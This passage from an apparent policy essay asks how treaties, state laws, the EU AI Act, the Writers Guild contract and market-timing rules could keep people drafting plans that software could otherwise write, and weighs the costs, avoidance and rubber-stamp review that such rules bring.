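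Exercises could give a rival more useful evidence by testing whether staffs can still plan by hand. REAIM's text suggests voluntary table-top exercises and visits, and inspectors could go further by asking a staff to plan an operation in a room without computers. If a country has 200 headquarters and the staffs at 60 of them can no longer plan by hand, inspectors who visit five at random have about an 84% chance of finding at least one of the 60. With one visit, the chance is only 30%. The staffs would plan an invented operation, so they wouldn't need to reveal any real plans.

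Such a test measures skill rather than daily practice, so a headquarters could pass by training four officers for the inspection while software drafts every real plan. Keeping the skill might still be enough for some purposes, because a force that can plan by hand can slow down in a crisis and keep operating if it has to switch its software off.

Speed can also suggest that a force is using machine-drafted plans, because software drafts much faster than people. A force that responds to one surprise after another, each within a minute, is probably not relying on human drafters, unless they wrote the responses in advance. To hide this, it would have to delay its responses, losing the speed it broke the agreement to gain. It could still benefit if the machine's plans were also better than human ones.

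### Keeping human drafters without a treaty

Even without a treaty, a state may keep human drafters for their resilience and skill, especially for slow plans, where having a person settle the concept adds very little time.

In the earlier two-firm example, automating alone raised earnings by 3. A government facing the same stakes would keep its human drafters whatever its rival did if it expected the harm from accidents and lost skill to exceed that gain. Human control of nuclear weapons seems to be such a case, judging by Sullivan's remark that neither country was about to give it up.

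A state has less self-interested reason to hold back when some of the harm falls on others. Suppose machine drafting is worth 3 to the state that adopts it, but adds a 10% chance of an accidental clash in which each side would lose 20. The state's own expected loss is 2, less than its gain, so it goes ahead. Its rival also loses 2 on average, but the state has no reason to count that loss. An agreement could leave both sides better off, but each would still gain by breaking it, so they would need some way to check compliance.

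### Whether such promises hold

There are some strong precedents for such agreements failing. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it. Planning software would be far easier to hide than a germ laboratory. Fear of a rival can also lead a state to leave a treaty it has honestly kept. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states recently left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined. A government that thought machine drafting was winning a war for its enemy would probably do the same, though it might not even need to withdraw from an agreement that relies on vague words like "appropriate" and "involved".

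Other promises have lasted without inspections. In 1995 states agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, under the same convention they now use to discuss autonomous weapons. Armies have largely kept to the ban. They gave up little because they had other ways to disable soldiers, and blinding hundreds of soldiers in a battle would have been hard to conceal.

A promise to keep human drafters has only the first of these advantages. Armies would give up little by having a person write the concept for defending a border, or for moving a brigade over nine hours. But if a state let software write it instead, there would be no visible injuries to reveal the breach. An agreement is probably least likely to hold for urgent air strikes and network defence, where armies would give up a lot by keeping the promise and could easily break it in secret.

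A country that wants human first drafts for its own reasons could require them by domestic law and check compliance itself, even if it could never prove compliance to a rival. In the United States, Congress can demand classified logs that no foreign inspector will see, and military investigators can question the officers who signed them.

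## Commercial rules that bind all competitors at once

A government that wants people to draft plans can check on its own firms far more easily than on a rival's army, because it has inspectors and courts. A rule that covers every competitor also ensures that firms that keep human drafters don't lose out to firms that automate. In the two-firm example, each firm earns 10 if both keep their human drafters, but either could earn 13 by automating alone. If a law prevents machine drafting, both continue to earn 10.

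A law that only requires a person to review the machine's plan does much less to preserve human drafting. Suppose reviewers cost each automated firm 1. A firm then earns 12 by automating instead of 10 if its rival keeps human drafters, and 7 instead of 6 if its rival automates. Both firms therefore let software draft the plans and hire people to check them. Most existing rules require only this kind of review.

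### Treatment plans in Illinois

On 1 August 2025, the governor of Illinois signed the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which reserves therapy for licensed professionals and limits how they use AI (Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*, 2025).

That title fits the act's ban on chatbots that offer therapy by themselves. The act is probably much milder on treatment plans. A therapist may not let AI "generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without review and approval", which implies that AI may write the plan if the therapist reviews and approves it.

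The act could also be read more strictly, as barring AI from drafting treatment plans at all. Another part of it allows therapists to use AI only for administrative tasks, such as scheduling, and for "supplementary support", such as keeping records. Neither may involve therapeutic communication, which includes working with a client to develop a treatment plan. But the stricter reading would leave the words about review and approval with no purpose, and courts usually try to give every phrase in a law some effect.

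Under either reading, the therapist has to talk with the client, because AI may not engage in any form of therapeutic communication with clients. A therapist who agrees on the main goals with a client and then has software write them up has produced a human-drafted plan. But the act doesn't require that order, so a therapist could instead give the software notes from the first session, ask for a plan, and approve the result.

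The act therefore leaves some competitive pressure in place. It protects therapists from chatbots that charge almost nothing, but not from other therapists who review a program's plans instead of writing their own. Suppose one therapist spends 40 minutes writing each plan and another spends 10 minutes reviewing a program's plan. With six new clients a week, the second therapist saves three hours, enough for about three more sessions.

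Each violation can cost up to $10,000, a large sum for a small practice. But the act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so its limits on AI don't clearly apply to a psychiatrist who uses software to draft treatment plans.

### Refusals by health insurers in California

California's law concerns a later step, when the patient's insurer decides whether a treatment the doctor has proposed is medically necessary and therefore whether to pay for it. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified clinician may decide that. The rule took effect on 1 January 2025 and covers health plans, disability insurers and their contractors, according to Proskauer's *This New Year California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*.

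Much of this was already law, and a California Assembly analysis notes that insurers were already using licensed clinicians to decide such requests. Under the older text, no "individual" other than a clinician could refuse care for medical reasons. An insurer might have argued that a program isn't an individual, and the new law removes that argument.

The law protects the role of the insurer's human reviewer but not human drafting. The treating doctor can still use software to write the request. The insurer's software can also assess the request before the reviewer does, since the law specifies the information the software must base its "determination" on. A program could therefore draft a refusal, with reasons, for a physician to consider.

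But the law is more specific than the Illinois act about what review involves. The clinician has to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An insurer would be breaking the law if its physicians signed refusals without opening the patients' files, even though a person had approved each one. The clinician can also check the software's conclusion against the treating doctor's recommendation, whereas a therapist reviewing a machine's plan has no second opinion to check it against. The state can also inspect the software.

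### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

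These rules all protect human review. For example, software that assigns shifts according to workers' past behaviour counts as high-risk because it affects their employment. A manager must be able to change the rota it produces, but nobody has to draft one first.

The article doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it a few days before. The National Law Review gives the new date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment, as 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The EU's stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than it had expected.

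Even then, the article will not cover most of the plans that people have worried about handing to software. The AI Act excludes military systems. Its high-risk list also omits retailers' purchase orders and airline fares, so an airline in Europe could let software set every fare without giving anyone the power to change it.

### The screenwriters' contract

A screenplay is also a plan, since it sets out what actors and crew will film. The contract that protects Hollywood writers' role as screenplay authors comes closer than any of these laws to protecting human drafting.

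The Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike on 2 May 2023 and reached a tentative agreement with the studios on 24 September, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. AI was one of several issues. McGuireWoods reports that the guild had demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts, not serve as source material, and not be trained on its members' work.

The guild won limits on studios' use of AI that stop short of a ban. The agreement, WGA (2023), states that AI is not a writer and that its output is not "literary material", the contract's term for scripts and similar work. A studio may still give a writer an AI-written script and ask for a rewrite, but it must disclose where the script came from and pay and credit the writer as though the script did not exist. WGA East's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA*, written for members, states more strongly that AI "can't write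 or rewrite literary material".

The pay rule removes the saving from using software to write a first draft. Suppose, with invented figures, that a first screenplay costs $100,000 and a rewrite costs $40,000. Without the rule, a studio could generate a first draft for almost nothing, pay a writer $40,000 to fix it, and save about $60,000. Under the contract, the studio must pay the writer at least the minimum for a first screenplay, plus the extra sum due when a writer starts with no assigned material, so the generated draft doesn't reduce the fee. The same applies if software produces only the story, because the studio must then pay for both a story and a script.

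The studios also agreed not to get around this by publishing machine-written material. Otherwise a studio could have released an AI-written novel and then paid a writer only to adapt it.

The rule doesn't guarantee that the main idea comes from a person. A studio that likes a machine's story can pay a writer the full fee and tell them to follow that story. The film's plan would then be machine-drafted, even though a person received the pay and credit for a first draft. The studio might do this because the machine's draft is good or because using it saves a few weeks. The article on AI also doesn't forbid a studio from filming a machine's script that no writer has touched.

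Writers can also choose to hand over the drafting. A studio can't require a writer to use AI to write, but it can agree if the writer asks. The result counts as literary material and earns the normal fee. A writer who gets permission and works twice as fast could accept more jobs than one who writes every line. Competition between writers could therefore still push towards machine drafts, even though competition between studios no longer does so as a way to save on fees.

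The 2026 negotiations did not change these terms. The new agreement (WGA, 2026) amends only one paragraph of the article on AI. Studios must now notify the guild in writing if they are paid to license scripts for training a commercial AI system, and must discuss the licence if the guild asks. This requirement does not affect who drafts new scripts. Members ratified the contract with 90.38% in favour (WGA, 2026), and it runs until 1 May 2030.

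The studios therefore accepted the same drafting rules for four more years, although software writes much better than it did in 2023. The rules may be only a small burden to them. The studios may also have prioritized other issues, since a WGA summary describes the writers' health fund as a key focus of the talks.

The contract shows that a whole industry can keep people as its paid first writers, at least for a few years. This was possible because the guild bargained with the major studios as a group, so no studio had to fear that another would save money by using machine drafts. But a contract that sets the price of a script can't make studios order more scripts. In its summary, the guild also mentions that writing jobs have declined because the industry has contracted, but it doesn't blame AI for the contraction.

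| Rule | Can software write the first draft? | What the rule reserves for people |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy law | Probably, if a therapist approves it | Review, and all therapeutic conversation |
| California insurance law | Yes | The decision to refuse or change care |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes | The power to override or stop the software |
| Writers' contract | Yes, but with no saving on the writer's fee | The first writer's pay and credit |

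### Removing the reward for speed

A rule can also change what a firm gains by being faster, without restricting its machines. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, contains the clearest proposal, which is for stock markets.

Most stock exchanges handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose firm A has offered to sell 1,000 shares at $10.00, and news makes them worth $10.10. A tries to cancel its offer while firm B tries to accept it. If B's message arrives five millionths of a second before A's, B makes $100. If this happens 10,000 times a day, B makes $1 million a day from a lead that no human could notice. A therefore has good reason to buy a faster connection, and B then has good reason to buy an even faster one.

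Budish, Cramton and Shim propose frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, then matches them all together at one price. B's lead matters only if the news comes so late in the interval that B's message makes the deadline and A's misses it. That window lasts 5 of the interval's 100,000 microseconds, so B wins this way about once in 20,000 times. Its average gain falls from $100 to half a cent, or from $1 million a day to $50. Even that overstates B's gain if other firms also make the deadline, because they will bid against B and push the price towards $10.10.

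Their data suggest that traders' heavy spending on speed was mostly wasted. They studied two investments that follow the same index of American shares, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When one price moved, the other briefly lagged, and a fast trader could profit from the gap. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of a gap fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each gap stayed about the same.

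### A speed bump and an empty trading floor

The American exchange IEX took a simpler approach, sending orders through a coil of about 38 miles of optical fibre that delayed them by 350 microseconds. The delay applied to everyone, so a trader whose order entered the coil five microseconds before another's kept that lead at the end.

The delay instead protected one kind of order, in which an investor asks the exchange to keep the order's price in line with the wider market. When prices move elsewhere, a fast trader can trade against such an order at the old price before the exchange has updated it. Prices from other exchanges reached IEX's computers without passing through the coil, so IEX could usually update the order before the fast trader's message arrived.

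IEX handled only a few per cent of American share trading, and traders who wanted speed could use other exchanges. Its speed bump therefore protected some of its own customers but did not end the race to trade faster. A rule would have to cover all the exchanges to do that.

On 23 March 2020, the New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor because of COVID-19, and all its trading became electronic. In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Jonathan Brogaard, Matthew Ringgenberg and Dominik Roesch compared what happened to its shares with what happened to shares listed elsewhere. Without human floor traders, trading costs rose, prices became more volatile, and pricing errors grew. The effects were strongest around the auctions that open and close each day's trading.

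People were therefore still useful in a market where software had long been far faster. They seem to have helped most in the auctions, where large orders trade at a set time and a few microseconds matter little. The comparison with other shares removes much of the effect of the pandemic, but probably not all of it. Floor brokers could also place some types of order that nobody else could, so part of their value may have come from that privilege rather than their judgement.

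### Where the comparison with trading fails

Batch auctions held every tenth of a second wouldn't bring human drafters back to the stock market. That interval is still far too short for a person to write an order, so software would write nearly all of them. If a person needs 20 minutes to settle the main idea of a plan, a rule meant to preserve human drafting has to set an interval of at least 20 minutes.

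They also depend on an exchange that handles every order and controls the timing. Some commercial plans are subject to similar controls. When a city asks builders for sealed bids by noon on Friday, a firm gains no advantage by finishing on Tuesday. In Western Australia, fuel stations must report the next day's price in advance and then keep it for 24 hours. Most purchasing plans have no common deadline, and no authority can make two armies wait for each other.

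In retail pricing, a common timetable could help customers even if it didn't lead shops to keep human drafters. If a law made both shops in the tablet example set prices on Sunday and keep them for a week, both would charge less. They would also earn less, so neither would welcome the law.

A timetable removes the reward for planning faster, but companies still gain from lower costs or better plans. Amazon automated its orders mainly to cut costs, so a rule that every retailer must order on Mondays would not have changed that decision. When companies automate for these other reasons, a rule would have to protect human drafters directly, as the writers' contract does for scripts, or make automation more expensive, as an automation tax would do more generally.

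Delay can also do harm. Society loses almost nothing if a share trade happens a tenth of a second later, but a patient may need a treatment plan at once, and a company may need an immediate plan for handling a newly discovered software flaw.

### Cost and quality

The most obvious objection to these rules is that customers pay for them. If writing a treatment plan takes a therapist 30 minutes longer than reviewing one, and an hour of the therapist's time costs $100, human drafting adds $50 per client, or 5% of the price of ten $100 sessions. Some people who could barely afford therapy would go without it.

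A rule could reduce this cost by requiring a person to write only the concept. The therapist might spend five minutes recording the main goals and proposed approach, then let software write the rest. That would add about $8 instead of $50. Even $8 would be hard to justify for each of thousands of routine purchase orders, but it is easier to justify for a treatment plan, which affects one person for months.

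The quality of the plans is a harder problem for a law that requires human drafting. In Gertner's study of chest and abdominal wounds, expert judges rejected the program's plans less often than the care patients had received. If the law kept better plans from patients, the main harm would be injuries and deaths. The best reply is that a law can require a human to write the first draft and still let a machine critique it. Before protecting human drafting in emergency medicine, legislators should want evidence on whether those critiques would prevent most of the bad plans.

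### Firms that move elsewhere

A firm cannot easily escape a rule by moving if the rule applies wherever its customers are. Illinois regulates therapy offered to the public in the state, including over the internet, so a company that moved its office to Indiana would still have to follow Illinois law when serving people in Illinois. The EU AI Act similarly covers foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output.

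Even when a rule binds every competing company, customers can switch to services it doesn't cover. The Illinois act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and a person in distress can open a general chatbot at any hour. If human-drafted therapy becomes much more expensive than the alternatives, the law may protect the therapist's role in a shrinking share of cases.

Rules that apply to the producer are easier to avoid. The writers' contract binds only the companies that signed it, so a film made abroad by another company can compete for the same viewers. This gives the guild a reason not to ask for too much. A rule that added 1% to a film's budget would probably not drive production abroad by itself, but one that added 20% might.

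### Review that becomes a formality

Laws that require human review depend on how carefully the reviewers work, and competition can push reviewers to hurry even when the law binds everyone. A therapist who approves a plan in 20 seconds formally complies with the Illinois act and has more time for clients than one who spends 20 minutes on the review.

Regulators could test reviewers, but it would take some effort. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly studies of whether the oversight works. A checklist can show that a reviewer had the power to reject a plan, but it reveals little about whether the reviewer read the plan.

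One practical test is for an inspector to plant, say, 20 faulty refusals among the cases that an insurer's physicians review. If the physicians catch 18, the review is probably real, but if they catch 4, the insurer is using them mainly for their signatures. The inspector would have to stop the other 16 refusals before they reached patients, and could then fine the insurer or limit how many cases each physician handles in a day.

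The writers' contract needs less monitoring because the guild only has to find out what the studio paid, not how carefully a writer read a machine's draft, and the writer has every reason to report an underpayment. This makes the contract easier to enforce than a treaty between armies, since enforcing one would mean establishing who thought of each plan. A studio could still hide a draft's origin, but it would gain little if it hired the writer for a first screenplay anyway.

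Careless review would also do less harm if therapists had to record the goals of treatment before seeing the software's plan.

### Rules that protect incumbents

The people who ask for these rules often benefit from them. The California Medical Association's *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere* (2024) explains that the association, which represents doctors, sponsored the state's insurance law. Screenwriters negotiated the rules on screenwriting. Licensed therapists gain when Illinois bars chatbots that would cost much less. Some of these rules may therefore protect incomes more than they protect patients or audiences.

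A rule can be good even if the group proposing it stands to gain. Patients also benefit when a physician reads their file before an insurer refuses to pay for an operation. A better test is whether the rule would make sense if a different group had proposed it. Requiring a clinician to consider a patient's history passes fairly easily. It is harder to defend a rule that stops a cheap program from helping people who would otherwise get no therapy, without good evidence that the program harms them.

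Rules can also favour large firms over small ones. A company with 10,000 employees can spread the cost of lawyers, audits and trained overseers much more thinly than one with ten. The EU partly acknowledged this in its 2026 amendment to the AI Act, which extends several of the Act's concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones.

Rules that protect human review also save fewer jobs than incumbents might hope. If one therapist can review the plans that four used to write, the law protects the reviewer's job but not the hours of work the others lose. To protect its drafters, a profession would have to ask for a different rule.

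An expiry date would help ease the remaining suspicion. When the writers' contract ends in 2030, the guild will have to persuade the studios again, using whatever people have learned by then about machine-written scripts. The Illinois act has no end date, so legislators would have to revisit it if clients did better with machine-drafted plans.
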